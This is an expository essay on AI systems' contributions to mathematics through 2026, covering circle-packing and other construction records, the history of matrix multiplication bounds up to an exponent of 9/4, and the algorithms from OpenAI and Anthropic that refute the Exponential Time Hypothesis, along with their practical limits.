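AlphaEvolve improved the sum by 0.0019, ShinkaEvolve added another 0.00012, and the next two systems showed no further improvement at six decimal places. With 32 circles, TTT-Discover raised AlphaEvolve's sum from 2.937944 to 2.939572, an increase of 0.06 per cent.

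Even the lead over AlphaEvolve is weak evidence of which system searches better. Existing records were listed to three decimals, so AlphaEvolve's developers published a simplified packing with truncated values that was just good enough to beat the listed record. Others then refined that packing, and a brief new run of AlphaEvolve beat their results. Georgiev and colleagues think further gains on this problem depend largely on how much computing people are willing to use.

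The evaluators also differ in how much overlap they allow. *ThetaEvolve* notes that AlphaEvolve's evaluator allowed none, while others tolerated errors of up to a millionth or a ten-millionth. With 26 circles, a tolerance of a millionth can add about 0.00001 to the sum, which is too little to explain ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve but enough to make comparisons in the seventh decimal meaningless.

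The answer is also easy to look up now. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it solves problems. Its queries on this task included requests for the record coordinates and for the code of ThetaEvolve's best program. A system that finds these has not shown that it can discover a packing. Even when a system has no web access, later developers know which score is attainable, and AlphaEvolve's experience with Nikodym sets shows how valuable that knowledge can be. The task is still in use, for instance in *EvoAlloc* (October 2026).

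Costs are harder to compare, because few of the systems report them for the same problem. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, for a total of $28. Its system is a single script that makes one model call per round and keeps only the current best program. FunSearch's estimated $800 to $1,400 per experiment was for a different and probably harder problem, so the two figures don't give a rate of decline. But the $28 result does show that someone with a small budget can now set easier records.

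### Jumps, plateaus and the room that remains

Within a single search, progress tends to come in jumps. On the flatness problem, AlphaEvolve improved from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. The mathematicians Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a construction in whichever direction improves it fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it also found gradient methods, and with some further tricks it reached 0.961. The kissing record similarly came from small steps, a large improvement by one agent, and then two or three days of refinement.

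The gains usually shrink from one system to the next. On the lowest-peak problem, the record before AlphaEvolve was 1.5099. Three of AlphaEvolve's constructions scored 1.5053, 1.5040 and 1.5032, and TTT-Discover reached 1.5029. The successive improvements were about 0.0046, 0.0013, 0.0008 and 0.0003. Part of the last improvement may reflect finer detail, since TTT-Discover's function has 30,000 steps and AlphaEvolve's had 1,319.

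A forecaster might take such a series as a sign that a limit is near. The proven bounds give a better idea of how much room is left:

| Problem | Best construction | Proven limit | Room left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting numbers into halves | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.5 |
| Flatness of a sum | 0.961 | 1 | 4 |
| Lowest peak of a sum | 1.5029 | 1.28 | 15 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 604 | 868 | 44 |

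On the first problem, no system can improve the construction by much more than half a per cent. On the other three, the limits may be far from the true optimum, so the remaining improvement could be anything up to the figure shown.

Some records cannot be improved. On an Erdős problem about products that are one less than a number with a repeated prime factor, AlphaEvolve only matched the standard construction, and a proof soon showed that nothing better exists for large sizes. But on another problem, about sums and differences, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then returned to ideas closer to the original construction and reached 1.1731, a slightly larger gain than AlphaEvolve's.

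### How important are these results?

One argument against program-search results is that the language model seems to need little mathematics. In FunSearch it receives two short functions and writes a third, about a million times, with no sign that it understands what the result is for. On this view, the results come mainly from the evaluator and the number of attempts, and the model only supplies plausible edits. The programs often support this view. The example in *EvoAlloc* tries five starting layouts for the circles, improves each by simulated annealing and finishes with linear programming, all of them textbook methods.

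The best evidence that the source of edits matters is FunSearch's control experiment, in which random edits failed even with about 25 times as many programs. AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer samples than FunSearch. Unlike FunSearch, it benefits from stronger models, which indicates that the model contributes more than variety.

Some constructions have also led to more conventional mathematics. AlphaEvolve's first attempt at three-dimensional Nikodym sets was too complicated to analyse, but Tao simplified it by hand and proved a better bound. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve's polynomials exposed an oversight in the researchers' analysis. The researchers corrected it and conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician soon proved. For one family of sets, a second AI system proved the construction's size, and a third converted the proof into a form that a computer could check.

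These replies show that the model matters and that the results can be useful, but not that program search produces deep ideas, and Georgiev and colleagues don't claim that it does. They found AlphaEvolve best at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight. Its main advantage is that it can be tried on many problems. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, and on one problem about routing traffic round a ring, hours of work replaced what had taken an earlier researcher weeks. This let four people try 67 problems and improve many records by small amounts.

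### Searching for proofs of hardness

Program search can also help establish stronger limits on what algorithms can achieve. Georgiev and colleagues report that Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to establish new hardness results for approximating the travelling salesman problem with the triangle inequality and for approximating MAX-k-CUT. MAX-k-CUT is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into k groups so that as many links as possible run between groups.

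Proofs of this kind often depend on a "gadget", a small structure that translates one piece of a hard problem into a piece of another. Suppose it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can be satisfied at once from systems in which at most half can, and a gadget replaces each equation with a small graph that contributes 10 links to the best division if the equation holds and 9 if it fails. The best division then has about 10 links per equation for the first kind of system and at most 9.5 for the second, so guaranteeing more than 95 per cent of the optimum is NP-hard. A better gadget, contributing 5 links or 4, would lower that threshold to 90 per cent.

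Finding a good gadget is a search for a construction that an evaluator can score. The evaluator may have to try every way of dividing the gadget's nodes, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the gadget's size. But it only has to do this for one small graph, and the resulting theorem covers instances of every size.

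## Matrix multiplication from 1969 to the exponent 9/4

An algorithm for multiplying small matrices is also a construction, a finite list of products that anyone can check by expanding the brackets. Researchers have kept two records since 1969: the fewest multiplications known for matrices of a given small size, and the slowest known growth in that number as the matrices get larger. AI systems have lowered the first record by one or two multiplications for 4×4 matrices. They have lowered the second by far more than people did in the previous four decades, to a value that nobody can improve.

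### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), so the standard method takes eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that nobody could do it with fewer. He found a way to do it with seven:

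- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the product is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅, and the bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In m₃ + m₅, for example, −ah and +ah cancel, leaving af + bh.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions where the standard one needs four, so it doesn't save time on single numbers. But the eight letters can stand for blocks of a larger matrix, because the formulas never swap the order of two factors. Adding two m × m blocks takes m² steps, while multiplying them the standard way takes about m³, so for large blocks, avoiding one multiplication saves many more steps than the extra additions require.

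The same trick works inside each of the seven block products. Two levels multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and ten levels multiply matrices of side 1,024 with about 282 million instead of 1.07 billion. Multiplying two matrices of side n = 2ᵏ takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n to the power log₂ 7, or about n²·⁸⁰⁷. Any other small algorithm that multiplies v×v matrices with r multiplications can be repeated in the same way, giving the exponent log r / log v.

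The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any algorithm for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2 because just writing down the answer takes about n² steps (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

The tensor rank is the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices of a given size. The tensor is a three-dimensional array of numbers, with one dimension for the entries of each matrix and one for the entries of the answer, so for 2×2 matrices it measures 4 × 4 × 4. It has a 1 wherever a product of two entries belongs in an entry of the answer, as ae belongs in the top left, and a 0 everywhere else. Each multiplication in an algorithm contributes one simple pattern to this array, and the rank is the smallest number of these patterns that add up to the whole array. For 2×2 matrices the rank is seven, so no method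 can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's at that size. Finding the rank of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard.

### The record for 4×4 matrices

For more than fifty years, nobody found a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications and can be applied recursively to blocks. Winograd had found a method that uses 48, but it requires xy = yx, which does not generally hold when x and y are blocks.

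The next advance came from AlphaTensor, which DeepMind (2022) presented as the first AI system for discovering new, provably correct algorithms for tasks like this one. It treats the search as a single-player game. The board is the tensor, which is 16 × 16 × 16 for 4×4 matrices. Each move subtracts one simple pattern, and the player tries to reduce the tensor to zeros in as few moves as possible. The moves then give the multiplications of a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor learned by playing, like the AlphaZero programs that Jones trained on Hex, but with far more choices. Even in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, the 4×4 game offers about 280 trillion moves at each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) compares this with the 18 moves available on a Rubik's Cube.

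AlphaTensor found an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only modulo 2. Modulo 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so an algorithm can rely on cancellations that fail for ordinary numbers. The record for ordinary numbers stayed at 49. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor lowered the record from 98 to 96.

Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had lowered the 5×5 record to 95. The MetaFilter discussion *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* says they also matched the 4×4 result, using elementary methods. They jokingly named DeepMind's algorithm with a long string of its authors' initials, which one commenter read as a reminder that a human team had found it.

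AlphaEvolve, the program-search system, reached 48 multiplications for 4x4 matrices of complex numbers in 2025. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind tried it on 54 matrix sizes, and it matched the best known result on 38, improved on 14 and fell short on two. People again responded quickly, and by June *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) had removed the need for complex numbers.

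| Year | Multiplications for 4×4 | Works for | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 49 | Any numbers | Strassen |
| 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | AlphaTensor |
| May 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | AlphaEvolve |
| June 2025 | 48 | Ordinary fractions | Human researchers |

The June algorithm divides by 4 and 8, which is impossible modulo 2, so the records of 47 and 48 apply to different kinds of arithmetic. The record for ordinary numbers was still 48 in March 2026. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced the rounding error but not the number of multiplications.

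By this measure, the first improvement in half a century was the smallest possible. Applying the 48-multiplication algorithm recursively gives an exponent of about 2.792, compared with Strassen's 2.807. An earlier small explicit algorithm by Smirnov, which multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications, already gave a better exponent of about 2.774.

Progress has also been slow in proving how many multiplications an algorithm must use. For 3×3 matrices modulo 2, Wang (2026) raised the proven minimum from 19, where it had stood since 2003, to 20. A program found the proof in an hour and a half on a laptop by working through the possible cases systematically. The best known 3×3 algorithm, from 1976, uses 23 multiplications, so the exact minimum is still unknown even for matrices this small.

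### The long crawl of the exponent

The exponent fell quickly at first because researchers looked beyond better small algorithms. Bini and colleagues showed that algorithms whose error shrinks towards zero give the same exponent as exact ones. Schönhage found that computing several unrelated matrix products together can take less work than computing them one at a time. In 1986 Strassen introduced the laser method. It starts with a tensor that is easy to compute but isn't a matrix product, multiplies it by itself many times, and deletes parts of the result until only separate matrix products remain.

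Coppersmith and Winograd found an especially good starting tensor in 1987. Nearly all later progress came from analysing it more carefully. Davie and Stothers (2013), in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*, described their own gain over Coppersmith and Winograd as "a small improvement". By the 2020s the analysis had turned into a large numerical optimization problem. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports using AlphaEvolve to design a better optimizer for it. These are some of the records:

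| Date | Upper bound on ω | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Standard method |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven multiplications |
| 1979 | 2.780 | Bini and colleagues' approximate algorithms |
| 1981 | 2.522 | Schönhage's simultaneous products |
| 1986 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method |
| 1987 | 2.37548 | Coppersmith and Winograd's tensor |
| 2013 | 2.37369 | Davie and Stothers |
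| 2014 | 2.37286 | Le Gall |
| 2024 | 2.37134 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.37118 | Laser method tuned with AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI, from polynomial multiplication |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI, from polynomial multiplication |

OpenAI published its algorithm on 6 October 2026 in one of several hundred manuscripts. On 24 November it added a proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

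### How polynomials give 9/4

The October algorithm uses the fact that polynomials can be multiplied with few multiplications. Multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients term by term takes ab multiplications. But the product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 points determine it. One can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the values, and work back to the coefficients. Only the a + b − 1 multiplications of values count, because the other steps multiply by fixed constants.

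OpenAI's models found a way to pack three such products into one. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial f by p and by r, where all three have two coefficients. We can put p in the first two places of a longer polynomial g, which has seven places numbered 0 to 6, and r in the last two. In f × g, the product f × p fills places 0 to 2 and f × r fills places 5 to 7, leaving places 3 and 4 empty.

The free places of g can hold a third polynomial q, with three coefficients, multiplied by a tiny number ε. The product of f and εq spreads over places 2 to 5. At places 2 and 5 it adds an error to the other two products, but this error is a multiple of ε and vanishes as ε shrinks. Places 3 and 4 contain nothing else, so dividing them by ε gives two coefficients of f × q. The long product takes 2 + 7 − 1 = 8 multiplications, while computing the three parts separately would take three each, or nine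 in total.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gets from polynomials to matrices by starting with the shortest case. Multiplying a polynomial with a single coefficient by a longer one is the same as multiplying a number by a row of numbers, which is the simplest matrix product. Repeated packing turns long polynomial products into a growing collection of these simple products, and combining them in all three directions of the tensor gives products of large square matrices.

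OpenAI's proof doesn't give the resulting algorithm explicitly. It uses a theory of Strassen's in which every tensor has a range of consistent values, and the highest value determines how many multiplications the tensor needs in the long run. The packing rule and a few others restrict these values so that none for matrix multiplication corresponds to an exponent above 9/4.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built an explicit algorithm instead, and his version makes it easier to see where the number comes from. He uses c polynomial multiplications to obtain c + 2 products. The number of products therefore rises by a fraction 2/c, while the polynomials have to be longer by a fraction of about 3/c. For each choice of c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

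(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 the exponent is 3, no better than the standard method. With c = 5 it is 2.49, and with c = 10 it is 2.367, lower than any exponent the laser method had achieved. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

Pass was among many researchers who re-proved the result within weeks. Amanov and colleagues extended it from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026) gave another explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) simplified the proof so that it no longer needs the theory of prices. The original release included a Lean version of the algorithm's proof, as Fortnow (2026)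 reported the next day in *Open No More*.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of this method's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. The laser method also had a limit, since researchers had shown that even broad generalizations of it could not get below about 2.308.

### Why no algorithm can do better

Before November, the best lower bounds on the number of multiplications needed to multiply n×n matrices were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n². A constant factor doesn't change the exponent, so nothing ruled out ω = 2.

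Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the new argument, which takes 111 pages and works by contradiction. It concerns networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, where each node handles at most three bits. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to shrink these networks repeatedly, without limit. But by a separate theorem, their size per input bit can't fall below a fixed power of the word length. Enough rounds of shrinking would break that limit, so no such algorithm exists.

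The exponent 9/4 comes from a geometric argument. Matrix multiplication involves two input matrices and an output, and each pair shares one index (the two inputs, for example, share the index that the multiplication sums over). The proof places the three matrices at points in a space and gives each shared index a weight based on the distance between its two points. In the critical case, the points are the tips of a tripod with three arms of length 1, so each pair of tips is 2 apart and the three distances add up to 6. The unit for this total is the weight of one bit shared by all three points, which Zhou (2026) gives as 8/3 in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. Dividing 6 by 8/3 gives 9/4.

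OpenAI released a Lean proof that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field. In early December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported that two separate checking programs had accepted an independent rebuild of all 592 files, about 258,000 lines. The Lean proof covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

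### What a forecaster would have predicted

The matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.0041 between 1987 and 2024, or about 0.00011 a year. The decline was quite regular, and a forecaster who fitted a line to it in 2025 would have predicted an exponent of about 2.3711 for 2026. The record set with AlphaEvolve's help in August 2026 was 2.3712. A month later the exponent fell to 9/4, or 2.25, which the earlier trend would not have reached until around the year 3100.

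The drop in the exponent from August to October is step-like progress in the strict sense. By the AI Impacts method, it is a discontinuity of about 1,100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the earlier trend was so flat that the size of the drop, 0.121, is more informative. It is 28 times as large as all the earlier progress since 1987, and about 750 times as large as the gain from tuning the laser method with AlphaEvolve.

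A line fitted to the whole record since 1969 would have given a better forecast, but still not a good one. It falls by about 0.008 a year, giving 2.355 for 2026 and reaching 2.25 around 2039. The full record would have been more useful as a list of jumps. The exponent fell by 0.1 or more three times between 1969 and 1987, each time because of a new idea, and never in the next 38 years. Three such jumps in 56 years suggest a chance of about 5 per cent in any given year. That rate would have been a reasonable warning that the smooth trend could break, though it doesn't show whether AI made a break more likely. The proven limit on the laser method was another warning, since it meant that any large fall had to come from a different approach.

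Expert opinion did not predict the final value either. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2. Aaronson saw no strong argument either way, but had expected that proving any lower bound above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. When the exponent stood at 2.25 in October, anyone who trusted the majority would have expected it to fall further. Seven weeks later, a lower bound that depends on no unproved hypothesis ruled this out.

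### Matrices of practical size

None of this makes computers multiply matrices faster today. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the constants that the exponent leaves out are enormous. For matrices of side 10,000, n²·²⁵ is about 170 times smaller than Strassen's n²·⁸⁰⁷, so Strassen's algorithm is still faster at that size if the new algorithm's constant is more than about 170 times as large.

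The cap is also of little use for small matrices. It implies that multiplying 3×3 matrices block by block takes at least 3²·²⁵, or 12, multiplications, well below the minimum of 20 that Wang proved modulo 2. For 4×4 matrices it implies at least 23, so it does not rule out large improvements on 48. Such improvements would be easier to use than a lower exponent, although they save less than the counts suggest. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2 per cent at one level of repetition and about 12 per cent at six levels, which is the number needed for matrices of side 4,096. Extra additions and rounding errors can offset a saving of that size.

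In theory the effect is larger, because many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra have running times that depend on ω. *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products* (2026) extended the October method to matrices that aren't square, which matter for problems such as finding shortest paths between all pairs of points. Amanov and colleagues give the example of multiplying an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix, which takes n⁵ multiplications by the standard method and now takes only slightly more than n⁴, the number of entries in the answer. *Batch range mode in O(n+Q)^1.395* (2026) soon used the rectangular bounds to speed up finding the most common value in each of many stretches of a list. This speedup is also theoretical, because the algorithm has the same enormous constants.

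## The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the limits that remain

The matrix multiplication algorithm of 6 October 2026 broke a record. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm for 3-SAT could be. Since 1999, complexity theorists had used it to explain why progress on SAT and many related problems had almost stopped.

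### Why 3-SAT was supposed to stay exponential

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps. For 10,000 variables, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 2³⁸⁶³ for the PPSZ algorithm, which takes 1.307ⁿ steps.

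The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns longer clauses. If SETH holds, then for any base b below 2, such as 1.999, there is some clause length at which no algorithm can guarantee an answer in bⁿ steps. For long clauses, no algorithm would then do much better than trying every assignment.

The known algorithms were consistent with both hypotheses. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has the golden ratio, about 1.618, as its base. *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) gives the best bases by then as 1.307 for randomized algorithms and 1.328 for deterministic ones. No known algorithm had a base as low as 1.9999 for clauses of unlimited length.

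ETH implied that, whatever the algorithm, each doubling of compute would add only a fixed number of variables to the largest 3-SAT formula a solver was guaranteed to settle.

The hypotheses also explained why progress had stalled on other problems. ETH ruled out any faster algorithm that would lead to a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Paturi (2018), in *Genesis of ETH and SETH*, gave this ability to explain stalled progress as a main reason to study such conjectures. Fortnow gives examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Finding k mutual friends among n people by trying every group of k takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better in general. SETH implied a similar limit for finding two lists, among n lists of zeros and ones, that never both have a one in the same place. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps,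 and under SETH no algorithm could do it in n¹·⁹⁹ steps for long enough lists.

Few people openly doubted SETH. In the talk *On the Strong Exponential*, Ryan Williams said he believed it was false, called this a minority opinion, and said there was no chance anyone would prove him wrong in his lifetime.

### Two refutations in two days

An internal research version of Claude found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October 2026. It wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input, according to *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the company then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's preprint to 17 October, with a revision on 25 October. Both companies announced their results on 26 October, and Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent.

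Each algorithm counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. The running time is about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant that depends on the length of the clauses. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, however small, the exponent eventually falls below cn. That contradicts ETH. The same bound holds for every fixed clause length, so SETH is false too.

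Both proofs have versions in Lean. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider therefore compared the two and found the Lean statement correct for the weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize the study of them. Computational Complexity reports that the experts for this one are Williams and the two proposers of ETH. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that give up some speed for clarity. Mazor and Pass had an even simpler proof a month later, according to John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH*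 (2026).

The problem had been open for 27 years, and two systems solved it by different methods within about a day of each other. The models at both companies had probably recently become good enough to solve it, which explains the timing better than luck does. OpenAI's large release on 6 October may also have drawn attention to problems of this kind.

### How the algorithm splits a formula

However one divides the variables of a hard formula into two groups, many clauses contain variables from both. If 100 variables could be split into two groups of 50 with no such clauses, one could count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the two counts. That would mean trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer.

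Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain how OpenAI's main algorithm gets round this. It builds a family of related problems, one for each value of a number T. At T = 0 the problem is the original formula, and at certain other values it splits into groups. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can calculate it at values where the problem splits and use those results to work back to the count at T = 0.

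They give an example with two clauses, which in letters are

(a or b) and (b or c)

Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses: the four with b true, and the one with b false and a and c true. The clauses share b, so the formula doesn't split into separate parts. If each clause scores 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the product of the two scores, summed over all eight assignments, is 5. Replacing b in the second clause only with the blend (1 − T) × b + T × c, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, changes the total to 5 − 2T.

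At T = 1 the second clause is "c or c" and no longer contains b. The problem splits into (a or b), which has three satisfying assignments, and c, which has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 adds 2 and gives the correct count of 5. The slope takes the most computation because calculating it involves both groups again.

In large formulas, no single value of T can cut all the links between groups, so the algorithm lets clauses depend on summaries of other groups, such as how many of ten particular variables are true. It then tries every combination of summary values, and for each combination the groups are independent. If both groups of 50 had one such summary, there would be 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, and the total work would still be more than four trillion times less than exhaustive search. But smaller groups need more summaries,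 and using fewer values of T requires more slopes and higher rates of change. Most of the proof is about limiting all these quantities at once.

The number of groups grows extremely slowly, roughly as √(log n) / (log log n)². Taken literally, that formula gives about half a group for a million variables and does not reach two groups until n has about 25,000 digits. With only one group, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

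*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits and must agree on it. The algorithm rewrites these agreement conditions as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, merges groups of nodes within each term, and repeats the process on the merged network. Each level squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K), which explains the square root in the running time.

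### Why solvers run no faster

The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. With the hidden constant C set to 1, the formula gives about 1.63ⁿ steps for a million variables, slightly worse than the golden-ratio algorithm of 1985. It becomes permanently faster than 1.307ⁿ only at about 2²⁶¹ variables, or 4 × 10⁷⁸, close to the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. That figure uses natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does, and would be 2⁵⁶⁰ with base-2 logarithms.

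A constant of 1 is also far too generous. These are estimates of the sizes at which each comparison turns in favour of the new algorithms, written as powers of two:

| Comparison | Size is 2 to the power |
|---|---|
| Running-time formula with C = 1 against 1.307ⁿ | 261 |
| Running-time formula with C = 2 against 1.307ⁿ | 2,033 |
| OpenAI's sharper algorithm stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 131,071 |
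| OpenAI's main algorithm stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 10 billion |
| OpenAI's sharper bound beats 2ⁿ, few clauses per variable (Dias and Lima) | over 1 billion |
| Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms, one clause per variable (Majdoddin) | 33,858 |
| The same, after Majdoddin's improvements | 420 |
| Anthropic's bound beats them on all 3-SAT formulas (Majdoddin) | 2.2 trillion |
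| The same, after Majdoddin's improvements | 8.6 billion |

Szeider's figure for the sharper algorithm is much smaller than Dias and Lima's because an algorithm can stop being an exhaustive search long before it becomes faster than one. Even so, no computer could store a formula with 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, a number with 39,457 digits.

Better engineering might not help enough. Majdoddin proved that, under a simplified model of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's and all its known variations can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside this class, but Majdoddin estimates that its crossover point is even larger. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the conflict-driven solvers used in practice. He has not proved this, but the published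 constants give no reason to doubt it.

The shape of the progress therefore depends on what is measured. The best worst-case base for 3-SAT had been about 1.307 for fifteen years, and now any base above 1 is enough for large enough formulas, which is the largest drop possible. The number of competition formulas solved, however, did not change unusually in October 2026.

Even in theory, the refutation doesn't extend to all NP-hard problems. Computational Complexity points out that it doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem or subset sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities and 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, because translating either problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables. For example, a compact encoding of a tour writes each city's position in binary, which takes about 10,000 variables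 for 1,000 cities. In general, this encoding needs about n log n variables, but the new algorithm divides the exponent by less than √(log n), so the combined method is slower than 2ⁿ.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in several problems that require a connected solution. Problems that translate more compactly into 3-SAT do benefit, including Vertex Cover, the task of choosing the fewest nodes that touch every link of a graph.

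### What happened to the results that relied on ETH

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" is still correct, but we can no longer use it to conclude that the problem is hard, though it may be. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) responds to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant" and shows how much of that research can be saved.

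The suggested replacement for ETH is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power nᶜ steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The October algorithms don't come close to refuting this, because dividing n by something like √(log n) reduces it less than lowering its power does. Most lower bounds that used to rest on ETH carry over with a slight loss. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could solve formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines in much less than 2 to the power n⁰·⁵ steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2 to the power n⁰·⁴⁹⁹.

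The refutation did reopen some questions. The Cluster Editing problem is to decide whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a graph into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had used ETH to rule out algorithms whose running time grows subexponentially in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm. The algorithm required a new argument because the subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not transfer directly.

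The Satisfiability Hypothesis, the fallback now that ETH has failed, is also unproved, and ETH was not the only widely accepted limit to fail that month. OpenAI's models also produced an algorithm that multiplies two n-bit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, up to a constant. Most experts had thought n log n was optimal, but Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, finds the new bound plausible. Many experts were too optimistic about matrix multiplication, expecting an exponent of 2, whereas Maier reports that the proven limit is 9/4. Still, Harvey adds that most of the remarkable results in OpenAI's release were at least expected to be true. Expert consensus is therefore still useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof.

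### Approximation limits that became firmer

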